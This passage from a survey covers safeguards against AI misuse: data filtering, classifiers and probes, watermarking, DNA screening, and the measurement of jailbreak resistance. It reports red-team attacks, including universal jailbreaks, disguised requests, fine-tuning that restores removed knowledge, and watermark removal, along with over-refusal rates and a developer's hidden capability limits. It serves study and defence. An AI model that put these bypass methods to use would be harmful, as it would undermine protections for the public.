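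### "Deep Ignorance": filtering the training data

All these methods try to suppress something the model has already learned. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested whether a model that had never read about a dangerous subject would be harder to misuse. They trained several models from scratch, which few outside groups can afford to do. The models differed only in their training text and any safeguards added later.

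The researchers filtered the training text in two stages. For the first, a language model listed key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the topics in WMDP's biology section, and a simple program searched every document for them. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without going through the second stage, which reduced the computation needed.

The rest could go to a classifier, a small language model that distinguished documents about a dangerous topic from those that only used some of the same words. The researchers had trained it on 198,184 documents, including examples that experts had labelled. The classifier let them keep a harmless article that mentioned pathogens twice.

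Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came mostly from the web, and the last 50 billion contained more scientific and instructional text. The team compared two filters:

- The strong filter used only the list of terms and removed every document that contained at least two. This took out 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the last.
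- The weak filter was identical in the first phase but added the classifier in the last, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

The researchers trained the filtered models on extra text to make up for what they had removed, so less training couldn't explain a lower score. They estimate that the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model did. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

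The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They did much worse on WMDP's biology questions, as intended, and scored no better than chance on the version that presents each answer separately. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the ordinary multiple-choice version and slightly worse on the separate-answer version.

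The difference became much larger under attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens about the subjects they had filtered out. The filtered models still did poorly on the biology questions, while earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not affect the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking. This fits Qi and colleagues' account, since harmless training can restore knowledge that a safeguard has hidden but not knowledge the model never had.

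### How much protection filtering gives

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They think a lack of good training material is more likely to hold an attacker back. Even the relatively safe material in WMDP was expensive to produce, and dangerous material would be harder to collect and require more expertise. But nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need, and a government or a well-funded group could probably afford it.

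A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it. The researchers had a Claude model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers, then tested their own models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking made a model much worse at using it, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no model, even with both safeguards, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with access to the text.

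This is a serious limit because many people now use models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, the attacker could have found it without a model, so the marginal risk may be small. That answer is reasonable for isolated facts but weaker for a project that depends on interpreting dozens of technical papers, since a novice may find the papers but not understand them.

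The experiment also used fairly weak models. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and it scored only 18 points above chance on the more robust version, so filtering had a modest amount of knowledge to remove. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it still knows. The team tested only factual questions, so the results are little evidence of whether a filtered model could help someone with laboratory work.

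Filtering may not work for every kind of harm. In other studies, models trained on text without toxic or harmful material were sometimes easier to manipulate than ordinary ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs no specialised knowledge to be abusive or agree to a harmful request, whereas helping with a weapon requires precise facts that appear in only a small number of documents. If they are right, filtering is better suited to biological weapons than to harassment or scams.

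The researchers also trained models on false information about dangerous biology, hoping this would protect a model better than leaving a gap in its knowledge. It gave little or no extra protection and often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with the subject in general and so better at guessing answers.

### Larger models and newer methods

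The evidence so far suggests that filtering keeps working as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford on language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models than in smaller ones. However, the largest of those models was smaller than the ones in the "Deep Ignorance" study, and the models in both studies are much smaller than the best current systems. Outside researchers can't easily test filtering at that scale, because each test means training a large model at least twice.

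Developers also filter the training data for models that work with genes and proteins instead of ordinary language. For Evo 2, which learns from DNA, they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. For ESM3-open, they left out many viral proteins. Other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes. They had no unfiltered version to compare it with, so it isn't clear how much protection the filter had given. Anyone can download many viral genomes from public databases, so a shortage of training material would protect these models less than it may protect language models.

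Some researchers now try to do more than filter out unwanted text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternate ordinary training on filtered text with steps that make the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore performance on medical text as after filtering alone. For a given amount of protection, the method did less damage to other knowledge in larger models.

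A twentyfold increase would matter a great deal if attackers lack good training material. But this result measures how well a model predicts medical text, and a model might regain useful abilities before it fully catches up on that measure. TAR also looked strong until other researchers tried to break it, and they have had little time to try to break *DETER*, which came out only in November 2026.

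### The cost to legitimate science

A virologist developing a vaccine needs much of the same knowledge as someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous, so safeguards that remove this knowledge from a model remove it for both. RMU left Yi-34B unable to answer ordinary virology questions, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much text rather than too little. Standard tests may not show what a filtered model has lost, because few of their questions are about specialised research.

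Removing dangerous knowledge from a model damages its useful knowledge more in some subjects than in others. Li and colleagues think developers can remove the history of biological weapons programmes without doing much harm to what the model knows about medicine. They are more doubtful about hacking, where defenders need to recognise security flaws to fix them and so use mostly the same knowledge as attackers.

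Developers could keep two versions of a model and give approved scientists the one with full knowledge. Training both from scratch would be very expensive but may not be necessary. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could add the missing material later at a reasonable cost. The paper suggests that adding it would still be expensive for an attacker. With dual-use information, developers mainly want to control what users can get from a model, and the paper acknowledges that filtering is an imprecise way to do this. But it describes filtering as the safer choice while post-training safeguards remain weak.

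*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the dangerous text and putting a marker before each hazardous sentence during further pretraining. The company that runs the model controls the marker and can withhold it from ordinary users without removing the subject from what the model learns. This could preserve much more useful science than filtering does. But it works only for closed models, because anyone who downloaded the weights could supply the marker.

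## Safeguards placed around a model in use

A company that runs a closed model can use separate programs to check the model's inputs and outputs. These programs don't need to withstand fine-tuning, because customers never get the weights.

A well-protected service has several layers of safeguards, so a request that gets past one may still be stopped by the next. For example, someone might ask a model to break into a company's server and describe the job as a security test. One program checks the request before the model answers, and the model may then refuse. If the model goes ahead, another program can monitor its internal activity while it works, and a third can check the answer. Staff or software can later review what else the account has done.

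### Checking the request

Outside researchers have contributed a lot to the first check, because they can build a program that classifies text without access to the model it will protect. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an open classifier from two universities and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. It classifies whether a request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the model refused. Refusals need their own category because a test for harm alone would miss needless ones. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, a useful answer and a refusal are both harmless.

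WildGuard is a classifier trained on 86,759 examples, including jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In its developers' own test, using it as a filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%. Those attacks are now more than two years old, but anyone can retrain the classifier because its weights and data are public.

Some of the errors in a classifier like this occur because the boundary between harmful and harmless is unclear. Three people labelled each item in WildGuard's test set, and they agreed only moderately on which answers were harmful.

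If the request passes, the model may still refuse it because of its refusal training. Attackers can keep rewording a request until one version works, so companies also try to make repeated attempts costly. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, including those its biology classifier stops.

### Reading the model's internal activity

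A probe is a small classifier that works from a model's activations instead of its text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

z = w·h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations at one token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A score z of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 3 gives about 95%.

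Probes began as a research tool. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces them to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio, who wanted to know what information each layer of a model contains. Researchers later turned them into safety monitors. McKenzie and colleagues developed one version in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), with funding for the first authors from LASR Labs, a research programme. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that their own training method is closely related to it.

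Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain how Anthropic made probes work on live answers. A single odd token can produce a high score, so they average the scores over 16 tokens during training. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often starts innocently, so ordinary training would teach the probe to give the innocent part high scores too. They therefore weight each token's error in proportion to eᶻ, where z is the token's score, so that training concentrates on the tokens that look most harmful. For example, three tokens with scores of −2, 0 and 3 get about 1%, 5% and 95% of the weight.

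Probes need very little extra computation because they use activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. However, their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

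Developers have since built probes that take account of earlier messages. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested one at the developer Reflection AI. They divided long hacking conversations into chunks and labelled each one separately, so the probe could learn to tell a harmful request from the refusal that followed it. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a large language model that read the text, when both were set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations. The probe slowed the service by only 0.6%, although it needed an extra chip. An AI judge supplied all the labels, so the results show how well the probe reproduces that judge's decisions, including any mistakes.

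Outside researchers can develop probes only on open-weight models. A shortage of suitable software has also limited their work, because most tools for reading activations don't work inside the systems that serve many users at once. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a free library that works inside these systems. It can stop a response before the next token appears, or record activations without slowing the response.

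### Checking the answer

Companies lead the work on classifiers that check a model's answers as it writes them, and Anthropic has published the most detailed account. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of rules about what to allow and block. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, let the model explain high-school chemistry but not help someone purify a restricted chemical. The team used a helpful-only model to write example requests and answers for each rule. They then added translations, paraphrases and jailbreaks, and trained one classifier for requests and another for answers. When the rules change, developers can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

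The answer classifier estimates at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the system stops the answer. In tests on chemical weapons, a model with both classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers made the service refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computation needed to run it by 23.7%.

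A classifier that sees only a model's answer can miss disguised harmful content. Attackers persuaded a model to refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", and the answer looked like a recipe to anyone who hadn't seen the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

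### False alarms when misuse is rare

Nearly all requests are harmless, so most of the flags from even an accurate classifier are false alarms. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. A million requests include 10 harmful ones, and the classifier catches 9 or 10 of them. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,990 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 530 is correct.

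A slower, more accurate classifier can recheck the flagged requests. If it catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 9 harmful and 50 harmless requests remain flagged. Roughly one flag in seven is then correct, and the slower classifier runs on only about 5,000 requests.

The second check also lets the company make the first one more sensitive, because a flagged request is no longer refused automatically. The last row below assumes a first check that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

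| System | Harmful requests caught, out of 10 | Harmless requests blocked, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 9.5 | 5,000 |
| The same check, then a careful one | 9.0 | 50 |
| A more sensitive check, then the careful one | 9.4 | 500 |

These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In practice, a question that looks dangerous to one classifier often looks dangerous to another. If the careful check wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless requests it received, the 50 false alarms in the second row would become 500. Combining different kinds of classifier therefore helps. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from two text classifiers matched more closely than scores from a probe and a text classifier.

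Anthropic's newest published system resembles the last row. A probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a text classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. Anthropic ran it silently on real traffic for a month, without letting it block anything, and measured how often it would have refused. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with three earlier designs:

| Design | Computation, relative to the first design | Real requests refused |
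|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The newest design uses far less computation than the others but refuses slightly more requests than the two before it. The computation percentages are relative to the first set of classifiers, not to the model. If that set added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the newest design would add less than 1%.

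A refusal rate of 0.05% still means 500 refusals in every million requests. If only 10 of those million requests were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the refusals were mistakes.

### Who gets blocked

An average refusal rate can hide large differences between users. Anthropic blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and it made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model, because it could not yet reliably identify the dangerous ones. An update in August reduced these redirections by about 85%, mostly by letting through medical and educational questions, but researchers in virology,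 toxicology and drug development still got the weaker model.

Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify security flaws. Anthropic responded with a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding work more often. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version interrupts programmers about 60% less, partly because Anthropic now lets the model look for security flaws, though not write code to exploit them.

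Users can see these interruptions, but Anthropic had also placed hidden limits on Fable 5. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because attackers can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. Hidden limits are a particular problem for outside testers, who may conclude that a model lacks an ability when a safeguard has weakened its answers.

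### Reviewing an account over time

An attacker can split a job into requests that each look innocent. The attacker might separately ask how to list the software on a server, ask about a known flaw in that software, and ask for a short program that sends a message over a network. The pattern is visible only in the account's history.

Several flags on one account are also stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag. With the 0.5% error rate from the earlier example, a customer who sends 200 harmless requests gets one false flag on average. If errors were random, the chance of ten or more false flags would be about one in ten million. But errors tend to fall on the same people, and a virologist could easily get ten in a day, so somebody still has to look at what the customer was doing before closing the account.

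Outside researchers have contributed least to these safeguards because they don't have records of how models are used. OpenAI now monitors its models across most external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Developers don't always have the records either, since some business customers require them to keep no data. Anthropic addresses this with a system that stores the records in cloud storage the customer controls, where the customer's own staff do any human review by default. This should work well against a dishonest employee, but it is a weaker protection if the customer's management is behind the misuse.

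### Watermarks in text

A watermark can help people identify a model's text after it leaves the service. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland, describes an influential method. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into favoured and unfavoured tokens. It then slightly raises the scores of the favoured tokens, so the model picks them more often when several would do. Readers don't notice, but someone who knows the rule can reconstruct the division at each step and count the favoured tokens.

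The test compares that count with what chance would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, g is the number of favoured tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that the program favours at each step. Suppose γ is one half and a text has 200 tokens. A person unaware of the watermark would use about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07. If the text has 140 favoured tokens, then z = 40/7.07, or about 5.7. A person would produce a count that high by chance only about once in 100 million texts.

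Short texts give much weaker evidence. If 14 of 20 tokens are favoured, the share is the same 70%, but z is only 1.8. The method also works poorly on text that leaves the model little choice of words, such as a famous quotation or some computer code.

Rewording weakens the watermark. If somebody rewrites half of the 200-token text, that half goes back to about 50 favoured words out of 100, while the other half keeps about 70. The total falls to 120 and z to 2.8, below the common threshold of 4, at which about 3 human texts in 100,000 would be flagged as machine-written by chance. Translation can also remove the watermark, and people who run an open-weight model themselves can turn it off. Someone who works out which words the program favours can forge the watermark, making a human text look machine-written. Bengio and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that fairly simple changes could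 still remove or forge such signals, and that defences lagged behind attacks.

In July 2026 Anthropic and 190 other signatories adopted a code of practice on AI-generated content under the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic says it therefore has to watermark text from models released after 2 August 2026. Its watermark contains no information about the user, and nobody can detect it without the company's tool. The tool is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, so outsiders can begin to study a watermark in real use.

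Watermarks probably help investigators more than they prevent misuse. A mail filter could use a watermark to spot machine-written phishing only if it had access to the detector, and even then it could flag legitimate email, because many honest people also write email with AI. Criminals can also switch to a model without a watermark.

### Screening DNA orders

Some safeguards work whichever model an attacker uses, because they apply to a later step. Someone who wants to make a virus or a toxin from a digital design usually needs DNA, and most laboratories order it from specialised companies. Many of these companies check the customer's identity and use software to compare the order with known dangerous sequences. A person reviews any close match. These checks can stop even an attacker who has removed every safeguard from an open-weight model.

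Screening software looks for sequences similar to those of known dangerous proteins, and AI tools for protein design can weaken it. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and these tools can propose a protein with nearly the same shape but a very different sequence. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues tested how serious this problem was. They used open-source design tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins and ran the sequences through four screening programs.

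The programs recognised the natural proteins well but differed widely in how many variants they caught, and the weakest missed more than three-quarters. Wittmann and colleagues then worked with software makers and DNA companies on a patch. Afterwards, the programs caught an average of 72% of all variants and 97% of those most likely to work like the original protein. The second figure matters more because a variant that no longer works is not dangerous.

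For safety reasons, the researchers never made the proteins and relied on computer predictions to judge which would work. The remaining 3% could also be significant. If each working variant independently has a 3% chance of getting through, an attacker who orders 30 has a 60% chance that at least one will. But the software would flag the other orders, and the attacker couldn't tell from the sequence alone which variants would work. A greater weakness is that screening protects only against orders placed with companies that screen. SecureBio's tests showed that AI agents can also sometimes evade the software.

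The study shows that outsiders can test screening software without access to any company's language model, and that the software's makers can fix a flaw before attackers use it. The same base-rate problem applies, though. Almost all orders are for legitimate research, so software that flags looser matches will send human reviewers a larger number of harmless orders.

### Research without traffic data

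Without access to real traffic, outsiders who build classifiers for language models can't tell what share of the flags would be correct, which professions would get the most false alarms, or whether suspended attackers come back under new names.

Two public datasets give researchers some real chatbot conversations to study. WildChat contains about a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations from a website where people try out different models. Rao and colleagues collected jailbreak tactics from both to build WildGuard, though only 1,888 of its training examples are requests taken directly from these logs.

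Anthropic also uses WildChat, and its results give a rough idea of how well public data predict refusal rates on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The WildChat rate was the right order of magnitude but too high by factors of about 1.4 and 2.6.

Public data are less useful for studying attackers. If 1 request in 100,000 is seriously harmful, a million single-request conversations will contain about ten such requests, too few to train or test a classifier. People who know that researchers will publish their conversations are also less likely to plan a crime in them. Both datasets consist of chats from 2023 and 2024, so they are of little use for studying agents that work for hours with software tools.

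Outside researchers write most harmful examples themselves or have models generate them. Developers do too, and Sharma and colleagues even paid contractors for harmless examples instead of using customers' conversations. But a developer can also check its classifier against real traffic. It could do the same for an outsider's classifier by running it without acting on its alarms, as Anthropic did with its own, and publishing only how often it raises one. Outsiders wouldn't see anybody's conversations, but they would still need the developer's staff to judge which alarms were correct.

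## Testing whether safeguards hold

Researchers usually report how well safeguards resist misuse as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get harmful help. Two tests of the same model could produce rates of 1% and 50%, because the figure depends on which requests the testers make, how they grade the answers, how many attempts they count and how much effort they put in.

### Requests and graders

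Safeguards are much stronger on some subjects than on others, so a test's result can depend largely on which requests the testers choose. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the UK AI Security Institute's red team says the team might need about five hours to get past a model's safeguards on one kind of request and 10 minutes on another.

Until 2024, most research groups chose their own requests and graders, so readers couldn't easily compare their results. HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues released in February 2024, gave researchers a common set of 510 harmful requests and a free classifier to grade models' answers. It also fixed how much text the model writes, because a longer answer has more chances to include something harmful. The length alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. The team used HarmBench to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences.

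Souly and colleagues published StrongREJECT the same month to fix a different problem. Many graders counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if it was vague or wrong. The StrongREJECT grader checks whether the model refused, then rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't, and s and c are the ratings for specificity and convincingness. Suppose a model agrees to help, but its advice rates only 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness. A lenient grader would count this as a complete success, while StrongREJECT gives it (2 + 3 − 2)/8 = 0.375. Several jailbreaks that had looked very effective did poorly on this measure, partly because some jailbreaks make a model less capable, so it complies but gives worse answers.

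Newer tests also use this stricter definition of success. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with 360 requests about chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological, explosive and computer attacks. An answer counted as a success only if it satisfied three automated graders (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). One checked whether the model complied, another whether the answer addressed the request, and the third how many harmful details from a prepared list it contained. The researchers avoided requests that are harmful only because of a stated intention, since an attacker can leave the intention out.

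Members of the team also labelled 600 answers by hand. The automated graders matched these labels 89% of the time, wrongly flagging 2.3% of the failed attempts and missing 23.6% of the successful ones. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak "universal" only if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a subject. If the same error rates applied to a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests, it would score about 69% and wouldn't count as universal. FAR.AI's totals are therefore probably too low.

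For hacking, testers can largely avoid the grading problem by giving the model a task with a checkable outcome. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test of the company's best automatically discovered jailbreak on CyberGym, the benchmark of real software flaws. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first. It never succeeded after OpenAI's fixes, though that result covers only this one jailbreak.

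The industry consortium MLCommons has a trial benchmark that grades a system on ordinary requests, grades it again using widely known jailbreaks, and reports the difference as a "Resilience Gap". Readers also need the starting grade, because a system that falls from 60% safe answers to 55% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 99% to 85%, but is much less safe.

### How many attempts

An attacker can try again after a refusal. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how testers at the UK institute sent one system thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for a lethal mixture.

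If each attempt to bypass a safeguard has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts can therefore still fail against someone who spends a few hours trying.

A safeguard's measured failure rate depends heavily on how the developer counts attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers succeed about half the time when they get ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 6.7% of the time (1 − 0.5^(1/10)), so a developer could accurately describe the same safeguard as failing 7% or 50% of the time, depending on whether it counted single tries or sets of ten.

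Real attempts are rarely independent. An average success rate of 1% might mean that a model always answers one particular request in 100 and never answers the others. Repeating a refused request would then achieve nothing. Attackers can also learn from each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testers who see none can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out rates above 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials without a success.

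FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak methods on each model, and none was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all such combinations could work. Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at more than 100 million, so the random search could have missed 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

### How hard the testers try

FAR.AI also had one experienced red-teamer put together 500 combinations by hand. The results show how much skill can change the measured risk:

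| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert did better mostly on subjects where random search had already found weaknesses. Simple automated tests may therefore be a good way to find a model's weak areas, even if they greatly understate how weak those areas are.

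FAR.AI converts its results into the cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search, which was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation's summary, puts the cost for the other two models at more than $14,000, if one exists. These costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and doesn't adjust the attacks to the model's responses.

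A developer can train a safeguard on every published jailbreak, and a good score against those jailbreaks then shows little about how it would handle a new one. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly for this reason, and rebuilt them before testing. Real attackers also adjust to the safeguard they face. Once they learn how it works, they can look for cases its designers overlooked and change approach after each failure. A fair test therefore needs people who know the design, attack it specifically and keep adapting. Researchers who tested this way have defeated many published defences that had looked strong in their inventors' own tests, including some meant to resist fine-tuning.

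### What a good test involves

In February 2025 the UK institute proposed a procedure for developers that evaluate their own safeguards. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides it into five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A developer that forbids malicious hacking would write that its safeguards must prevent users from doing it, and specify which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
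2. Describe the planned safeguards. Some stop people with access from getting harmful help, some keep attackers from getting access, and some make sure that the others continue to work over time.
3. Collect evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can include red-teaming, fixed sets of requests and automated attacks. Third parties should gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
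4. Plan regular reassessments, because people may find new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The developer writes a justification, shows it to outsiders for criticism and, ideally, publishes a version with sensitive details removed.

Stating the requirement first makes it harder for a developer to choose a convenient standard after seeing the results. But the steps don't set a pass mark, and the developer makes the final decision.

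In Practice 4.2, NIST recommends choosing red team members for their expertise, varied perspectives and independence from the developer. They should have a clear goal, a measure of success and an incentive to succeed. If they work on a safe substitute for the harmful task, it should be no harder than the real one, because otherwise their failure would be weak evidence that the safeguards hold.

Red teams usually have less time and money than a serious attacker. NIST suggests that developers compensate by giving red teams extra access or breaking a complex task into parts. A team with two weeks might, for example, start with a version of the model that lacks one of its filters. Developers should also consider offering red teams a safe harbour.

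NIST asks developers to tell the red team at least as much as an attacker could know, and to record anything about the safeguards' design that they don't share. This minimum is hard to apply because nobody knows what attackers will work out after release. Giving testers the full design is safer, although the test may then overstate what an ordinary attacker could do.

### The GPT-5.5 case

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was then one of the most capable models at hacking. The UK institute had tested the model's safeguards beforehand. OpenAI reports that the institute needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak, which got prohibited answers to every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. An attacker would need to do that work only once, since a universal jailbreak doesn't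 need redesigning for each new request.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. It gave the institute a new version to test, but a configuration problem in that version kept the institute from verifying the final set-up. OpenAI also used other outside red teams, and says the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak from their work that OpenAI had verified. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI fixed the problems those teams found, but much weaker evidence about how long a skilled tester would need to find a new jailbreak.

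Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The article accepted that the new safeguards might be strong and that OpenAI's account monitoring gave some extra protection. It mainly objected that a private company was judging its own work, since the institute hadn't been able to check the final safeguards. The objection seems fair, because the first attack took only six hours and a retest would probably have delayed the release by days rather than months.

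### Are safeguards getting harder to defeat?

The UK institute often measures a safeguard by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The published times suggest large improvements in biology, but less progress in hacking:

| System | Subject | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model from 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Another leading model, released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours |
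| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, before its release in July 2026 | Hacking | Often within hours, in every round |

The two biology results come from a December 2025 review of the institute's tests. According to UK AISI, its tester broke the older model with a publicly known method but had to invent a method for the newer one. The institute expects a novice would take far longer. Even so, by the time of the review it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

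The hacking results are harder to compare because the institute had more help with GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave the testers the exact wording of the rules, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. Real attackers would have none of this. The extra information could have let the testers break stronger safeguards in about the same time as weaker ones.

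OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and four private red teams tested it for over a month. The company worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones. A few days after the release, FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, with fixed attacks and found no universal jailbreak. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had made its fixes by then and FAR.AI had left out attacks that adapt to the model. Together, they suggest that a model can do very well on a standard test and still be vulnerable to a determined expert.

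OpenAI's next major model seems to be more robust. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure appears to measure only the model's refusals, without the classifiers around it. It also can't show how long an expert would need to find a jailbreak outside that set.

Hacking is also harder to monitor, since attackers and defenders often make the same requests. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's monitoring system on difficult examples, the system caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% of those in hacking.

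Progress also varies between companies. The leader of the institute's red team says that some developers' latest models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others take about five hours. In data from a public competition, the institute found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). It thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters much more.

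Together, these results suggest that the best-defended models have become much harder for casual attackers to misuse. Experts can still usually bypass their safeguards, and someone who doesn't need the most capable model can choose one with weaker defenses.

### Refusing legitimate users

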